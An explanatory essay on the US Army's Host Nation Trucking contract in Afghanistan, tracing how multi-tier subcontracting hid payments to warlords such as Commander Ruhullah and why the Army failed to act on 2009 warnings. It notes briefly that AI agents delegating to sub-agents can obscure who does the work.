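# Subcontracting chains and the Afghan trucking payments to warlords, with the parallel to AI sub-agents

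## How the US Army hired Afghan trucks, and what a subcontracting chain is

From May 2009 to September 2011, the US military paid private companies to carry its supplies by road within Afghanistan under a contract called Host Nation Trucking (HNT). Eight companies were prime contractors, meaning they dealt directly with the government, and most hired other companies to do the driving and guarding. Those companies often hired others. At the end of these chains, warlords collected money for letting the trucks through. A congressional subcommittee's staff exposed the payments in June 2010, and military investigators later traced some of the money to insurgents.

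In Afghanistan and elsewhere, anyone who gives work to a party that passes it on can lose track of who does the work and how. This can now happen with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. An agent can split its task among other agents, and the person who set the task may see only the result.

### Supplying 200 outposts by road

Afghanistan has no coast, so most US supplies came ashore at Karachi and went north through parts of Pakistan where insurgents had strong support, according to the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs' *Warlord, Inc* (2010). A northern route through Central Asia was safer, but it took 10 to 20 days longer and cost two to three times as much. Aircraft brought in about a fifth of the cargo. Supplies went first to a few hubs, chiefly Bagram Airfield north of Kabul and Kandahar Airfield in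 the south, and from there had to reach more than 200 bases and combat outposts. Helicopters could carry little and broke down often, so the Army had to rely on trucks, even though the country had few paved roads and avalanches regularly closed the one tunnel between Kabul and the north.

Demand was also rising fast. US troop numbers rose from 31,800 to 68,000 during 2009, and President Obama's plan called for 100,000 by September 2010. The roads also became more dangerous. The US military recorded 8,159 incidents with improvised bombs in 2009, up from 3,867 in 2008.

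The Soviet Union, which occupied Afghanistan from 1979 to 1989, had faced this problem with its own soldiers. More than three quarters of Soviet combat forces regularly took part in convoy security, according to a 1995 study by Ali Ahmad Jalali and Lester Grau cited by the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs. (This is not the share on the road on any given day.) The burden kept the Soviet army from sustaining a larger occupation force and from controlling cities such as Kandahar, which gave American planners good reason to want a different arrangement.

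### The terms of the contract

Before HNT, the military ordered trucks under a blanket purchase agreement, a standing arrangement for repeat orders that is not a binding contract. The agreement had problems with bribery, including one case involving a US Army contracting officer. HNT was supposed to fix this, add capacity and simplify pricing. It was an "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" contract, which binds both sides to a minimum and a maximum and lets the government order what it needs in between.

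Thirty-five companies bid. The Army chose six on March 15, 2009, and work began on May 1 with a ceiling of $360 million for the whole contract. Within two weeks, the troop surge had pushed demand far above what planners expected. In July, an acting assistant secretary of the Army raised the ceiling to $2.16 billion, or $360 million for each of the six companies. For comparison, Afghanistan's economic output in 2009 was a little over $13 billion. Two more companies joined late in the year. DeYoung (2011), in *U.S. trucking funds reach Taliban, military-led investigation concludes*, reported that each company was guaranteed only $250,000 and that payments stayed far below the ceiling.

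For this the military got roughly 6,000 to 8,000 truck missions a month. They carried over 70 percent of the goods that reached US troops in the field, including food, fuel, ammunition and armored vehicles.

Section 4.9 of the statement of work, which was new in HNT, shaped the rest of the contract. It made the contractor "responsible for all security" and required convoys to run without military escorts unless the government decided otherwise. Each mission needed at least two security vehicles for every five trucks, with weapons from a government-approved list. In practice, a convoy of 300 trucks from Kabul to Kandahar traveled with 400 to 500 guards. A Defense Department lawyer had advised in 2006 that private security companies should not guard military convoys where hostile contact was likely, as it was on many Afghan roads in 2009.

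### What the Army got out of it

HNT succeeded at delivering supplies. The House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs, though highly critical, granted that the contractors supplied almost every US base and outpost and only rarely needed help from American troops. Contractors, Afghan drivers and hired guards bore nearly all the risk on the road, and soldiers who would have escorted convoys could do other work. DeYoung reported that officials also thought contractors were far cheaper than American resources in most cases.

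HNT's second aim was to put money into Afghan hands. At a September 2011 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Combat Corruption?* (2012), subcommittee chairman Jason Chaffetz described HNT as a way to both relieve the armed forces and promote the local economy. The Congressional Research Service's *Wartime Contracting in Afghanistan* (2011) explains that in a war against insurgents, a contract can be worth having even if it costs more or runs late, because it gives work to people who might otherwise join the other side. Trucking suited this aim because it employed many men who could not read and had few other prospects. One owner told the House staff that his company alone fed 20,000 people.

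The Army had sensible reasons to hire locally and to let somebody else organize the trucking. But doing both spread the work across many small Afghan firms that the Army could not easily identify.

### The eight prime contractors and the tiers below them

The eight companies were a mixed group. The descriptions below come from the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs.

| Prime contractor | Base or ownership | Source of its trucks |
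|---|---|---|
| NCL Holdings | Northern Virginia; its founder is the son of Afghanistan's then defense minister | Subcontractors only; no earlier experience of managing trucking |
| The Sandi Group | Washington, D.C. | Afghan subcontractors only |
| Mesopotamia Group and EMA | Joint venture of a Delaware company and an Afghan one | EMA's own trucks, plus owner-drivers from local tribes |
| HEB International Logistics | Dubai | Some of its own, but mainly Afghan subcontractors |
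| Anham | Dubai; American, Saudi and Jordanian investors | Its own trucks, for far fewer missions than the leading companies ran |
| Four Horsemen International and Three Bullets | Joint venture of a New Jersey security company and an Afghan transport company | Some of Three Bullets' own, plus owner-drivers |
| Afghan American Army Services | Afghan-owned; joined in November 2009 after protesting the award | Several local companies |
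| Guzar Mir Bacha Kot Transportation | Afghan-owned; joined in November 2009 to add capacity | Its own trucks |

Each prime contractor had to be able to supply up to 600 trucks. Military investigators later found that five of the eight had none and two had fewer than 200, according to DeYoung. But the table shows five of the eight primes with at least some trucks. The counts may differ because the investigators left out vehicles that belonged to the Afghan partners in the joint ventures, but that is a guess. Either way, most of the primes were brokers that paid someone with trucks to do the work and kept the rest of the contract money.

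The prime contractors were also largely using the same trucks. They told the House staff that Afghanistan had a limited pool of vehicles and that many of them competed for it through their subcontractors. Adding a prime contractor therefore did not necessarily add any trucks. For example, the Army brought in Guzar Mir Bacha Kot to increase capacity, but the company had already been working as a subcontractor for other HNT primes, so at least some of its fleet was presumably carrying HNT cargo before it signed a contract with the government.

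Contracting officials describe such a chain in tiers. In the usage that SIGAR's *Nonpayment of Afghan Contractors* (2017) follows (SIGAR is the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a US government watchdog), a company that the prime contractor hires is a first-tier subcontractor, a company that the first-tier subcontractor hires is in the second tier, and so on down. For an HNT mission the steps went roughly like this:

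1. The Army ordered a mission from a prime contractor.
2. The prime passed it to an Afghan trucking company, in the first tier. Many of these companies claimed to own trucks but were really brokerages themselves.
3. The trucking company passed it to a tribal trucking firm or to a man who owned and drove his own truck, in the second tier or lower. Often it did so without telling the prime.
4. Someone hired the guards. Sometimes this was the prime, but several primes left it entirely to the trucking company, which put the guards at least one tier further from the Army.
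5. The security company might then hire another one, or lend its license to a commander with his own men. Watan Risk Management, a registered firm, did this for Commander Ruhullah, who dominated the road from Kabul to Kandahar.

The actual chain was less orderly than a numbered list. The trucks and the guards formed separate branches that met only on the road, and the people in each branch could change from one mission to the next. Money could also go beyond the last subcontractor to policemen, officials or armed groups who had no contract but wanted to be paid.

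### Two lines of management, and nobody on the road

Two separate military hierarchies dealt with HNT. One ran the missions. The 484th Movement Control Battalion assigned and tracked them until February 2010, when the 419th took over, and both battalions reported to the 143rd Expeditionary Sustainment Command. The other hierarchy held legal authority over the contract. The Regional Contracting Center at Bagram awarded the contract and was supposed to make sure that the companies kept to it. The center reported through the senior contracting official for Afghanistan to a joint command for Iraq and Afghanistan. The people who could change or enforce the contract were therefore not the people who dealt with the trucks every day.

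Lieutenant Colonel David Elwell, who commanded the 484th, told the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs that nobody in the battalion had ever watched a convoy outside the bases. The battalion lacked the soldiers and vehicles to do so, and he said "It would have been a combat mission." The guards were also hard to inspect because, for security reasons, they could not enter the bases. They usually met the trucks many miles away, sometimes in another province. The officer in charge of technical oversight said the battalion had "zero visibility" into the subcontractors.

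The Army relied instead on reports, which all came originally from the Afghan subcontractors. The contracting officers relied on the battalion and the prime contractors, and the battalion relied on the prime contractors. The primes' Western managers had seldom seen a mission either, and relied on their Afghan subcontractors. An officer comparing the battalion's account with a prime contractor's might think that two sources agreed, when both accounts had come from one trucking broker.

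A third body, the Armed Contractor Oversight Directorate, was responsible for tracking private guards under US contracts, including subcontractors' guards. Its former director said it could not do this for HNT because the security companies kept subcontracting the work further.

This was partly due to a shortage of staff. The Congressional Research Service found that too few people were overseeing contracts across Afghanistan, and that many of them had no background in the work they oversaw. For example, officials with no construction experience had to judge whether a concrete slab could take 3,000 pounds of pressure per square inch. US staff generally stayed 4 to 12 months, while some contractors had been there for years.

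### Principal and agent

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal wants the work done, and the agent does it with some freedom over how. The difficulty is that the principal cannot see everything the agent does.

Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to redo a kitchen, and the builder hires an electrician. The homeowner does not know whether the electrician is any good. This is hidden information, a fact that the agent has and the principal lacks. Once the plaster is up, the homeowner also cannot tell whether the electrician grounded the wiring or skipped that step to save an afternoon, because the lights work either way, at least for a while. This is hidden action, something the agent does out of the principal's sight.

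HNT had both problems. The hidden information was who the guards were. In December 2009 one prime contractor sent the military two e-mails, three weeks apart, naming the security providers on its convoys. The first listed four and the second five, and only two names seem to appear on both lists, spelled differently. The hidden action was how the guards kept the trucks safe. A convoy might arrive undamaged because the guards fought well, because nobody attacked it, or because someone had paid the likely attackers. All three look the same from the receiving base, so the Army's easiest check, whether the goods had arrived, was poor evidence of what had happened on the way.

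A principal can deal with this by watching the agent, checking the agent's background before hiring, or writing the contract so that the agent is liable for failure. The Army had little ability to watch, so it relied on liability, and section 4.9 is a fairly pure example. But a contractor who must get the trucks through and is liable for any loss has a reason to pay a warlord if paying works better than fighting him.

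Adding tiers makes these problems worse. Each company in the middle is an agent of the company above it and a principal to the company below it. It has its own gaps in its knowledge, and it may have its own reasons to leave things out when it reports upward. Several HNT primes apparently could not have told the Army that Ruhullah guarded their trucks, because their subcontractors had hired him without telling them. Some information did reach the military. In 2009, a number of prime contractors told it that they were paying for safe passage, even though one would expect agents who profit from their principal's ignorance to keep quiet.

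### Privity of contract

The Army's trouble was partly legal. Privity of contract is the rule that a contract creates rights and duties only between those who made it. The US government had contracts only with the eight primes, so it could make contractual demands on them but not on the trucking brokers, the drivers or the guards.

Subcontracting can keep records out of the government's reach, as a case from the war in Iraq shows. KBR, a large American engineering and services company, ran dining halls for the Army there. In August 2003 it subcontracted with Tamimi, part of a Saudi conglomerate, according to Circuit Judge Wallach's opinion about the dining hall at Camp Anaconda. A Tamimi manager, Mohammad Shabbir Khan, later admitted paying KBR employees $133,000 in bribes to win $21.8 million in subcontracts to supply food, and went to prison. The Huffington Post Investigative Fund and Center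 for Public Integrity (2010) reported that after five years investigators still did not know where the bribe money had come from or whether taxpayers had overpaid for the food. Tamimi had refused to show its books to the Pentagon's auditors or to KBR, which asked on the auditors' behalf. KBR could hand over only the invoices it already had. Tamimi's ethics director said that the company had done nothing wrong and could find no missing $133,000 in its accounts.

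Investigators could not get Tamimi's records because the government lacked privity with the company and the company was Saudi. They could probably have compelled an American company to produce its records even without privity. The Army had sometimes picked Tamimi itself, but choosing a subcontractor does not make the government a party to the subcontract. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims noted that the statement of work for a base in Kuwait, issued in October 2002, specifically instructed KBR to subcontract with Tamimi.

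Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Contracting to look for waste in the Iraq and Afghanistan wars. CorpWatch's *Subcontracting Substandard Services* quotes its co-chair, Christopher Shays, making a similar point about subcontractors in general at a July 2010 hearing. He said the government could see little of their affairs and had little power to influence them.

The military held, DeYoung reported, that federal contracting rules did not require it to look closely below the prime contractors, and on some readings forbade it to. That position is hard to reconcile with the rules on armed guards. Congress had ordered the Defense Department in 2008 to regulate private security contractors in war zones, and the department's instruction of July 2009 defined "contractor" to include subcontractors. Privity limits what the government can claim under a contract, but the government can still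 regulate subcontractors, and it can require a prime contractor to write particular terms into its subcontracts through what lawyers call a flow-down clause. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, when HNT had been running for more than a year, Lieutenant General William Phillips promised a new clause to give the Army "greater visibility into subcontractors", including their banking, according to the Army News Service (2010).

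Privity also hurt Afghan subcontractors. A subcontractor who did the work and never got paid had no contractual claim on the US government, even if the government had already paid the prime contractor in full. SIGAR's *Subcontractor Nonpayment Issues* (2013) counted 183 complaints about non-payment among the 753 that came to SIGAR's hotline between 2009 and October 2012. SIGAR opened 52 investigations, covering $69 million in claimed debts. Some of the complaints had no merit; in one case, the subcontractor had done poor work and left the job unfinished. These figures are for reconstruction contracts rather than HNT, but the legal position was the same for anyone below a prime contractor.

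The contracts often made it harder for subcontractors to get paid. Many prime contractors used "pay when paid" clauses, which made the subcontractor wait for its money until the government had paid the prime. If the government rejected the prime's claim, or the prime never filed one, the subcontractor could wait indefinitely. Other clauses sent disputes to arbitration in the United States, usually in the prime's home state, which few Afghan firms could afford. American contracting officers could press a prime to pay, or could withhold money from it, but SIGAR points out that they were not required to do either.

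With no legal remedy, unpaid subcontractors blocked work sites, took equipment and got Afghan officials to issue arrest warrants for the prime contractors' staff. One threatened to set himself on fire outside the US embassy. Another told SIGAR that he had bought cars on credit and leased them to a prime contractor who neither paid him nor returned them, and that his creditors were threatening to kill him. Many blamed the United States because, as they saw it, the project was American and the Americans had not paid.

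A few did have the means to sue. Global Hub Logistics sued Tamerlane Global Services, the company that had hired it, and in October 2013 a jury awarded it $1,937,559 for cargo it had delivered in Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011. When SIGAR returned to the subject in 2017, it knew of no other such lawsuit since 2013.

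## Commander Ruhullah and the convoys on Highway 1

Most US supplies that came through Pakistan went to Bagram, but most of the surge troops arriving in 2010 went to Kandahar, so Highway 1, the main road from Kabul to Kandahar, carried much of what they needed. Commander Ruhullah dominated the road. Few Afghans had heard of him before September 2001, but by 2010 he had more than 600 armed men and, according to the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs, guarded more of the American supply chain than anyone else in the country.

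### From Bagram to Kandahar

The trucks loaded at Bagram, left the base without guards and met their escort at Maydan Shahr, a town just south of Kabul. Each driver usually brought an assistant, often a young son, and carried $400 to $1,000 in cash for food, fuel, tires and repairs. Afghan soldiers and policemen knew about the cash. The head of one trucking company ordered his drivers not to pay bribes at checkpoints. Officials impounded his trucks, and he had to fly out by helicopter to free the drivers.

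The trucks waited at Maydan Shahr, often for several days, until Ruhullah's sub-commanders had gathered 200 to 400 of them, even if some were already days or weeks overdue. The convoy then set off with several hundred of his men in pickup trucks and SUVs. The trip took about three days, with a different team of guards for each leg. Some of the escort vehicles had mounted heavy machine guns, and many others carried rocket-propelled grenades, although the military's list of approved weapons allowed nothing heavier than the AK-47 rifle. Ruhullah told the House staff that he had never heard of the Defense Department's rules for private guards and that they did not apply to him. He also complained about the price of ammunition, on which he said he spent $1.5 million a month.

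People who lived along the road suffered for this. American soldiers on Highway 1 complained that convoy guards, including Ruhullah's, fired into villages to scare off possible attackers. In November 2009 Lieutenant Colonel Dave Abrahams stopped two convoys outside his base, detained the guards and threatened to take away their permission to work for NATO. He later said he had been unable to carry out the threat.

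Contractors said that after reaching Kandahar, some drivers waited outside the airfield for several weeks before they could unload.

### How the chain hid him

For a typical convoy on this road, the chain looked like this:

US Army → prime contractor → Afghan trucking company → Watan Risk Management → Commander Ruhullah

Watan was a registered security company with a website, some Western managers and contracts to guard American bases. Its owners, the brothers Ahmed Rateb Popal and Rashid Popal, were cousins of President Hamid Karzai. Both had old convictions on US federal heroin charges, according to Type Investigations' *Congressional Investigation Confirms US Funds Afghan Warlords* (2010). The brothers spoke perfect English and dealt with foreigners, while Ruhullah ran the convoys under their license, largely as he saw fit. An American checking who guarded the trucks could therefore meet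 Watan's owners and see its license without learning anything about Ruhullah.

Seven of the eight prime contractors used Watan, either directly or through a subcontractor, and several of them apparently did not know that this meant relying on Ruhullah. The US government knew even less. The only people from the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies who had met him were Special Forces soldiers who once briefly detained him on drug charges that he says were false.

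Yet The Nation magazine had already published his name in November 2009. It also appears in both lists of guards that one prime contractor e-mailed to the military that December, once as "Rohulla Escort" and once as "Rohullah". Neither list mentions Watan, so the contract's managers had the commander's name but not his company's. The director of the Armed Contractor Oversight Directorate knew that Watan guarded trucks for several primes, but not how it operated or who ran its convoys. A search for "Rohullah" among the licensed security companies would presumably have found nothing. *Rule of the gun*, a New York Times article (Filkins, 2010), also linked him to another company, Commando Security, which escorted convoys west of Kandahar.

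At least one prime contractor seems to have subcontracted directly to Ruhullah. The military later set up a unit called Task Force 2010 to find out where its contract money went. The unit's documents list a "Rohullah" as a subcontractor of HEB, one of the eight primes, and put his receipts at $1.7 million in 2009 and 2010, according to CBS News' *$360M lost to Taliban, criminals in Afghanistan*.

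His fee could also be hidden in other costs. Filkins noted that trucking companies did not have to report what they paid for security. In June 2009 a manager at one prime contractor asked its trucking subcontractor about the 80 security vehicles in their operating plan. The subcontractor's chief executive replied that there might not always be 80, because some of the money for vehicles went to "Special Security" in the south and southwest. The manager was already paying $14,500 a truck for trips to those areas and asked a colleague whether they were paying for the same thing twice. The prime contractor could not tell from its own subcontractor's prices what it was buying, and the Army, one step further away, had little chance of finding out.

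### What the escort cost

Ruhullah charged up to $1,500 a truck between Maydan Shahr and Kandahar, and he said that he guarded about 3,500 US supply trucks a month. That gives a maximum of

$1,500 × 3,500 = $5.25 million a month, or $63 million a year.

The House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs estimated that Ruhullah and Watan made "several tens of millions" of dollars a year, which is consistent with that total. It would also be consistent if most customers paid much less. Filkins reported that security companies typically charged $800 to $2,500 a truck for a long stretch of highway, and at $800 the total would still be about $34 million a year.

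The number of trucks is the weak point, since it came from Ruhullah himself, but it is consistent with other figures. At 300 trucks per convoy, 3,500 trucks a month make about 12 convoys. If each spends three days on the road, one is usually under way and sometimes two. With 400 to 500 guards per convoy, a force of a little over 600 could just about cover them. But 3,500 is around half of all monthly HNT missions, which seems high for one road, even the main one. Some of the trucks may have been working under other contracts.

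Kim Denver, the Army's deputy assistant secretary for procurement, told a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing in September 2011 that the Army had so far paid the HNT prime contractors about $700 million, or roughly $25 million a month. If all of Ruhullah's trucks were HNT trucks and all paid the top price, about a fifth of that money was going to him and Watan. At that rate, the $1.7 million in the task force's documents would be about ten days of his business.

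Those figures are receipts before expenses. By Ruhullah's account, ammunition alone cost more than a quarter of even the highest figure. Watan also paid monthly bribes of $1,000 to $10,000 to governors, police chiefs, intelligence commanders and army units along the highway. One prime contractor told the House staff that Ruhullah gave local army commanders as much as $300,000 a month to supplement his guards. Ruhullah denied employing serving soldiers or policemen and said that he paid officials only because they forced him to.

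### Security or extortion

The contractors' phrase "protection payment" can mean money for an armed group to guard a convoy against others or money for the group not to attack it. The second is a protection racket, because the group selling the protection is also part of the danger. The House staff concluded that Ruhullah ran a racket but acknowledged that he did provide guards.

Ruhullah's customers mostly agreed. A former country manager for one prime contractor said companies had to pay him either to guard their trucks or to let them through, and believed the trucks would be "shot up" otherwise. An executive at a security company that used Highway 1 without paying said Ruhullah's men had attacked its convoys several times to scare it off the route.

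The most detailed evidence against Ruhullah is an incident report that the same company wrote in the summer of 2008, before HNT began. According to the report, the company's guards were sharing an escort with Ruhullah's. Minutes before an ambush, his vehicles were at the front of the convoy, away from the other guards, and his men were busy on their phones. Four vehicles came out of a village and waited for Ruhullah's to pass. Then 15 to 20 attackers opened fire on the company's guards, who recognized one of the four vehicles as belonging to Ruhullah's organization. His men never shot back. The report is damning if accurate, but the company was competing with him for business.

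A better comparison comes from a trucking contractor that tried both arrangements. It ran thousands of missions with Watan and had few serious incidents. The few times it used its own guards on Highway 1, attackers shot up its trucks, and a senior executive suspected Ruhullah. Because the company and the road were the same, the comparison rules out some other explanations, such as one company having worse drivers. But a few trips are a small sample, and the company's own guards may have been worse at the job because they rarely worked that road.

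In May 2010 the Afghan authorities banned Watan and another company, Compass Security, from the highway after two bloody confrontations with civilians. The ban took effect on May 14, and at 10:30 that morning, according to Filkins, attackers hit a NATO supply convoy near Maydan Shahr, killed an Afghan driver and a soldier, and burned a truck. More than 1,000 trucks were soon sitting on the highway, and within two weeks the government let both companies return. An Afghan official suspected that Watan had staged the attack. The governor who had pushed for the ban was less sure. He had noticed that Watan was attacked far less often than other companies, but thought the Taliban might just be afraid of it. The timing is suspicious, but an attack on the first day without Watan would also be likely if its guards had been keeping attackers away.

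Two of Watan's customers had unusually low losses. One reported losing seven trucks and two drivers to hostile action in more than 10,000 missions from May 2009 to April 2010, or about one truck per 1,400 missions. The other reported losing six trucks in about 15,000 missions from October 2009 to March 2010, or about one per 2,500. Other contractors reported a "high number of casualties". The former head of the Armed Contractor Oversight Directorate thought the gap between companies was more than coincidence and wanted intelligence analysts to investigate.

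I would not be able to settle much with those numbers, and neither could the military.

The managers who supplied the loss figures had an interest in looking reliable, and nobody from the Army watched the convoys. The figures cover all of each company's missions, not just those on Highway 1, and the first company used Watan for much but not all of its security. There is no loss rate for companies that did not use Watan. A fair test would compare both attacks and losses for convoys with and without Watan, on the same stretch of road in the same weeks.

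Reports of the guards' casualties also conflict. Ruhullah told the House staff that he had lost 450 men in the past year, which would be about three quarters of his force. Rashid Popal told Filkins that Watan had lost 250. American officials counted 27 guards killed and 38 wounded under the entire HNT contract between April 2009 and May 2010. Either the official reports missed nearly all of Ruhullah's fighting, or he fought less often than he claimed, in which case hard fighting cannot explain why his customers lost so few trucks.

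Ruhullah and the Popals denied paying the Taliban. Rashid Popal said that the Taliban were too decentralized to buy off and would not take money from "infidels", and Ruhullah pointed to the men he had lost. Popal also denied that Watan's men had colluded with insurgents or staged attacks to drum up business. He was much more open about bribing officials, and by his account Watan was a victim of extortion. "Why don't you ask me who I do pay?" he said, and began listing them. He recalled a governor once explaining that he needed the bribes to recover what he had paid for his post.

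Ruhullah's business was probably both security and extortion. Officials told Filkins that most, if not all, of the security companies did fight the Taliban. Contractors widely agreed that trucks without Ruhullah's protection were in more danger. Trucking companies had to pay him whether or not he caused that danger, and the claim that he did rests largely on the suspicions of customers and competitors.

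### One man on each road

One HNT contractor gave the House staff a list of the "escort provider" for each stretch of road between American bases. Two other men on the southern routes had even tighter control than Ruhullah. The figures below come from the House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs.

| Commander | Route | Forces | Price or income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhullah | Highway 1, Kabul to Kandahar | More than 600 guards | Up to $1,500 a truck |
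| Matiullah Khan | Kandahar to Tarin Kowt, the capital of Uruzgan province | More than 2,000 militiamen | $1,500 to $3,000 a truck |
| Abdul Razziq | Border crossing from Pakistan at Spin Boldak | 3,500 police | Reportedly $5 million to $6 million a month from all his border businesses |

A few companies used Highway 1 without paying Ruhullah, but none used Matiullah's road without paying Matiullah. He called himself the head of the provincial highway police, a force the government had disbanded years earlier, and every HNT contractor going to Uruzgan used him. Rashid Popal, who also used him, called him "a genius" and said Matiullah would kill anyone on his highway, Taliban or not. Ahmed Wali Karzai, the president's half-brother and the head of Kandahar's provincial council, credited Matiullah with making Uruzgan safe almost single-handedly.

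Dutch and Australian forces in Uruzgan also depended on Matiullah. Their suppliers sent more than 200 trucks a month, and press reports put his income from this at $4 million to $6 million a year, which roughly matches his prices. The Dutch had blocked his appointment as police chief because of his human rights record. A Dutch spokesman, asked about the payments, said that the defense ministry did not pay Matiullah directly and that local transporters could decide for themselves whether they needed protection. Subcontracting let the Dutch rely on his permission to use the road even though they had kept him out of the police job.

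Razziq was a border police officer and tribal leader who owned a trucking company. He was not a subcontractor, so even a complete list of HNT subcontractors would not have included him. American and NATO commanders told visiting members of Congress that he took a large cut of all the trucking through the crossing, but that they needed him too much to challenge him. In January 2010 General Stanley McChrystal, the commander of NATO forces, flew to Spin Boldak to encourage him to let more traffic through. Congressman Stephen Lynch told a 2011 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that Razziq had threatened to close the border if Lynch's delegation came to inspect the trucking. The delegation came anyway, with an American combat brigade, and Razziq closed the border until they left.

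This is why adding prime contractors did little to create competition. Suppose that eight companies bid to carry a load to Kandahar, and each expects to pay Ruhullah $1,500 a truck. Bidding can reduce the companies' margins and the drivers' pay, but not Ruhullah's price. Doubling the number of companies to 16 would still leave him as the only seller at Maydan Shahr. Competition can even favor the companies that pay him, because one that refuses may lose its trucks or turn down missions, and the Army then gives the work to another company. A rival to Ruhullah needed enough armed men to survive on his road, so trying to undercut him was liable to lead to fighting.

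Ruhullah hoped to reduce competition further. In 2010 he was planning the Kandahar Security Force, a licensed company that would bring together about two dozen unregistered commanders around Kandahar, with himself as president. Each commander would have his own contracts, and Ruhullah expected no rivalry among them. Ahmed Rateb Popal thought the plan would merely give warlords an official license. A NATO official told Filkins that Ahmed Wali Karzai was behind the plan and wanted "a cut of every contract". Karzai told the House staff that he had only helped to arrange a meeting, and Ruhullah said that Karzai would own no part of the company.

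### The case against Watan

Gary Motsek, the Pentagon official responsible for contractor policy, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in 2011 that the Defense Department had suspended operations with Watan immediately after the congressional hearing of June 2010. The department acted mainly because of Watan's weapons rather than its payments. Motsek admitted that the department had also failed to follow its own procedure for arming and vetting Watan's guards.

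In December 2010 the Army proposed to debar both Watan and Ruhullah, which would exclude them from new government contracts for a set time. The proposal alone stopped Watan from signing or renewing contracts. But its guards were apparently still working the following May. According to local officials cited in *8 private security guards killed in ISAF strike* (Himmat, 2011), an air strike by international forces killed eight of them as they escorted a supply convoy in Ghazni province, between Kabul and Kandahar. Either the suspension did not cover all of Watan's convoys, or it had not remained in effect.

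Watan hired a Washington law firm and fought the proposal. Its lawyers told the Army in January 2011 that the "so-called bribes" were legal "facilitation payments" for police protection, according to the Associated Press' *US officials to face questions about decision not to ban corrupt Afghan* (2011). In federal court, Watan argued that the Army had "allowed and encouraged" contractors to pay whatever it took to get convoys through. It accused the Army of preferring to secure safe passage with money rather than "guns, bullets and bodies". A judge dismissed the suit.

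Watan had a stronger case that the Army knew about the payments than that it encouraged them. Several prime contractors had told officers about protection payments in 2009, and the Army had kept sending the contractors out, but that did not show encouragement. But the Pentagon's witnesses at the 2011 hearing did not entirely reject Watan's account. Motsek said that such payments were clearly illegal under US law. Brigadier General Stephen Townsend agreed that in many cases contractors had no choice about paying, or believed they had none. Denver reported that the Army official in charge of debarments also regarded the payments as necessary.

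Ruhullah challenged his debarment separately and won. The Army reasoned that he was only a subordinate at Watan, and that he spoke no English and so could not have understood the contract or the House investigators' questions. The license and the paperwork were in Watan's name, which had kept him hidden from the Army and later helped to clear him.

Ruhullah's lawyer, Gerald Posner, also disputed the House staff's account that Ruhullah readily admitted bribing governors, police chiefs and generals. Posner said that Ruhullah had never personally paid a bribe, and that the staff had interviewed him without a professional, unbiased translator. In one session Rashid Popal had translated for him, at a time when the two were on bad terms because Ruhullah planned to leave the company. That is a fair objection to relying on the interview alone, but contractors and rivals also described his business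 in much the same way.

Watan settled on August 4, 2011. It agreed not to bid for US-funded convoy security work for three years, and the Army dropped the debarment. The Popals' other companies, in oil, gas, steel, construction and telecommunications, could carry on. Congressman John Tierney, who had led the House investigation, called this a slap on the wrist, since Watan had already decided to leave the convoy business. The Popals had told his staff in May 2010 that they were eager to get out. Uldric Fiore, the Army official who made the decision, told the Associated Press that debarment exists to protect the government, not to punish contractors. Even by that standard the result was odd, because the agreement kept Watan away from the convoys but left Ruhullah, who had run them, free to continue. Tierney said at the September hearing that Ruhullah was still guarding the road, and Townsend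 would say only that he was "not off our scope".

Matiullah eventually got the post that the Dutch had denied him. He was Uruzgan's provincial police chief when an assassin killed him in Kabul in March 2015, according to Afghan War News' *Matiullah Khan*. Razziq rose from colonel to general and built a security system that covered Kandahar province. He was also assassinated, and Tadin succeeded him. *Kandahar from Razeq to Tadin (1)* found that the Taliban had already begun to recover there while Razziq was alive.

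## The warnings of 2009 and why the Army did not act

Watan argued in court that the Army had let contractors pay for safe passage, and the Army could hardly claim it had not been told. Contractors began reporting such payments before HNT started. Through most of 2009 they kept reporting them to the battalion that ran the missions, the contracting officers, criminal investigators and the office that oversaw armed guards. The House Subcommittee on National Security and Foreign Affairs reconstructed most of these warnings from e-mails and interviews. It had less evidence about senior officers because the Defense Department would not allow formal interviews with personnel still deployed in Afghanistan.

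### A demand for $150,000 a month

In early 2009 a company that later became an HNT prime contractor sent the military a memorandum. The company reported that Taliban had asked it for money to let convoys through their area, and that other carriers were already paying.

HNT missions began on May 1. On May 9 the country manager of one prime contractor sent several officers a PowerPoint presentation about deliveries to Sharana, a US base in Paktika province. A local warlord controlled access to the base and wanted $150,000 a month. Another presentation, dated May 12 and possibly a later version of the first, named Pacha Khan Zadran, a member of parliament with his own militia, as the man who decided which companies could reach the bases in his area.

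The officers who received the May 9 presentation included Major Valen Koger, who was responsible for technical oversight of the contract at the 484th Movement Control Battalion. The country manager recalled telling him that the military should either deal with the warlord or give the company written permission to pay. Either answer would have made someone in the Army responsible for the payment. By the manager's account, Koger was sympathetic and took the matter to his superiors, but the "higher ups just didn't want to hear it". Koger did not remember the presentation but agreed that he had probably received it. He said that many people in the battalion saw such complaints as a "pattern of excuses" for poor performance.

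Koger had no soldiers to send to Sharana, but his superiors could have provided a military escort, which the contract let the government do whenever it chose. They could also have refused permission in writing or asked investigators to look into the warlord. There is no sign that they did any of this.

The contracting officer at the time heard similar reports from several companies, including that money was going "to the wrong side". She believed them because she could see no other reason for a company to report itself for something that might be illegal. The battalion had some reason for suspicion, since a company that is late or wants a higher price gains by blaming extortion. But confessing to a possible crime is a risky way to excuse a delay or justify a higher price, so her reading seems the better one. She also had more power than Koger, because a 2008 law allowed contracting officers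 to make a company remove guards who broke the rules and to end its contract if the violations continued.

### "Funding the insurgency"

The battalion and the contracting officers held monthly meetings with the contractors. At the July meeting the companies asked for permission to give their guards heavier weapons, such as machine guns and rocket-propelled grenades. One program manager argued that better-armed companies could choose their own guards and would no longer be "funding the insurgency" with an estimated $1.6 million to $2 million a week. He then e-mailed his notes to the other contractors, to Koger and to Lieutenant Colonel David Elwell, the battalion's commander. (The House staff dated the meeting July 9 but the notes July 7, so one of the dates is presumably wrong.)

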